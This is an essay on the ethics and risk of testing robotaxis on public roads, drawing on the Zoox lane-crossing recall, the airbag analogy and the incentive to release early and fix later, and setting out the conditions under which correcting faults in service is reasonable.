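*Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies testing on public roads are essentially experimenting on everyone their cars meet. Passengers can agree to this, but companies cannot ask every pedestrian and driver. San Francisco residents made the same complaint in public comments quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023). One wrote that companies were using the city as a laboratory and its people as "lab rats". The commenters are not a representative sample, but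 the validity of their objection does not depend on how many people share it.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study emergency treatments on patients who cannot give consent. US rules allow some of this research if the researchers consult representatives of the community, among other safeguards. *Mutual Benefit* suggests that approval by public authorities can serve much the same purpose for autonomous cars, if companies give those authorities the data they need. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) would judge any new technology by the principles that govern experiments on people: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people justly. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* adds that a real experiment requires close monitoring and the ability to stop it.

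This answer holds only if regulators know what is happening. They could not give informed approval on the public's behalf when Cruise omitted from its account that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The second objection, that someone may get hurt before the company corrects a fault, applies even when people consent. On 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases in which its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). It released a partial repair in November and the rest on 19 December, 115 days after the first event. None of the crossings caused a collision, but by the rule of three the chance of a collision could still have been as high as 5 per cent per crossing.

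Supporters of early release reply that delay also harms people, and that other safety technologies improved after release. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, cite airbags, which caused an estimated 320 deaths in the United States up to the start of 2009. Manufacturers changed the design as they learned about the dangers, and NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. The comparison is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify skipping affordable tests that could prevent deaths.

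### Shared faults and the incentive to test

Shared software can give every car in a fleet the same fault, as it did at Zoox, but it also lets one warning and one repair serve the whole fleet.

This reply weakens as a fleet grows. Suppose a fault causes one event per million miles, and the company takes ten days after noticing the fault to restrict its cars. At Waymo's mid-2026 mileage, the fleet would have between five and six more events in that time. A fleet five times as large would have about 28, and its operator would have to act within two days to keep the number the same. Even immediate action may be too late if something affects all the cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. Companies should therefore simulate fleet-wide emergencies before expanding.

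Companies may also test less when repairs are cheap. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models this choice for ordinary software. Developing a repair costs about the same however many customers need it, so a vendor with a large market has a reason to release a product with more bugs and fix them later. In the model, a company that faces competition and has the more valuable product releases it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also spends more on repairs.

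Early release can benefit customers in this model because they get the product sooner. But the model describes products whose bugs mostly inconvenience their buyers, whereas a robotaxi can injure someone who gets no benefit from it. Robotaxi companies have stronger reasons to avoid faults than most software vendors. *Patching the Cloud* explains that a vendor that runs its own software bears more of the cost of defects, and a robotaxi operator is in a similar position. The operator can also lose its permit, as Cruise did. Even so, an operator that can repair its cars quickly may gain from releasing early without careful testing. Regulators can reduce this temptation by requiring specific tests before release and penalising companies that skip them.

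### When a company can rely on correcting faults in service

The harm from a fault depends on how bad each event is, how many events happen before anyone notices and how many more happen before the company restricts its cars. Relying on field correction is therefore reasonable only if the possible harm is limited, the fault is easy to see and the company can restrict its cars quickly. The company must also be able to check the repair, or the fault may remain unnoticed in the cars. The table applies these conditions to two behaviours.

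| Condition | Stopping too far from a passenger's address | Failing to brake for a child who steps out between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is limited | Usually a longer walk | The first event could be fatal |
| The fault is visible | The car can record the distance on every trip | The car may have no record of a child it did not detect |
| Restriction is fast | The company can switch to approved stopping places the same day | Most city streets have parked cars, so the company would have to slow or suspend the whole service |
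| The repair can be checked | Thousands of trips a day provide evidence | Such encounters are rare in ordinary driving |

A company can reasonably improve its choice of stopping places after release. If 4,000 cars each make 20 trips a day, 1 per cent of the fleet makes 800 trips a day. If a repair reduces the share of badly placed stops in that group from 5 per cent to 2.5, the daily number falls from 40 to 20, and engineers will probably see the difference within a day or two. The company still has to rule out some places in advance, such as the far side of a fast road that the passenger would have to cross on foot.

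Braking for a child fails all four conditions, so before release the company needs strong evidence from simulation, closed-track tests with dummies and separate tests of each sensor. Field data can then show whether children step out more often, or closer to the vehicle, than the company assumed in those tests.

Many faults meet only some of the conditions. Zoox noticed its car in the fire scene and could keep other cars away from fires it knew about, but it can hardly check the repair from ordinary driving. The software had caused one such event in 58 days of use. If the fleet met smoke as often as before, it would need about three years without another event to reach the 5 per cent level in the before-and-after test described earlier. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* warns that its statistical results apply only between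 significant software updates, and Zoox will probably release many of those within three years. Zoox will have to test the cars in smoke on a closed course to find out whether the repair works.
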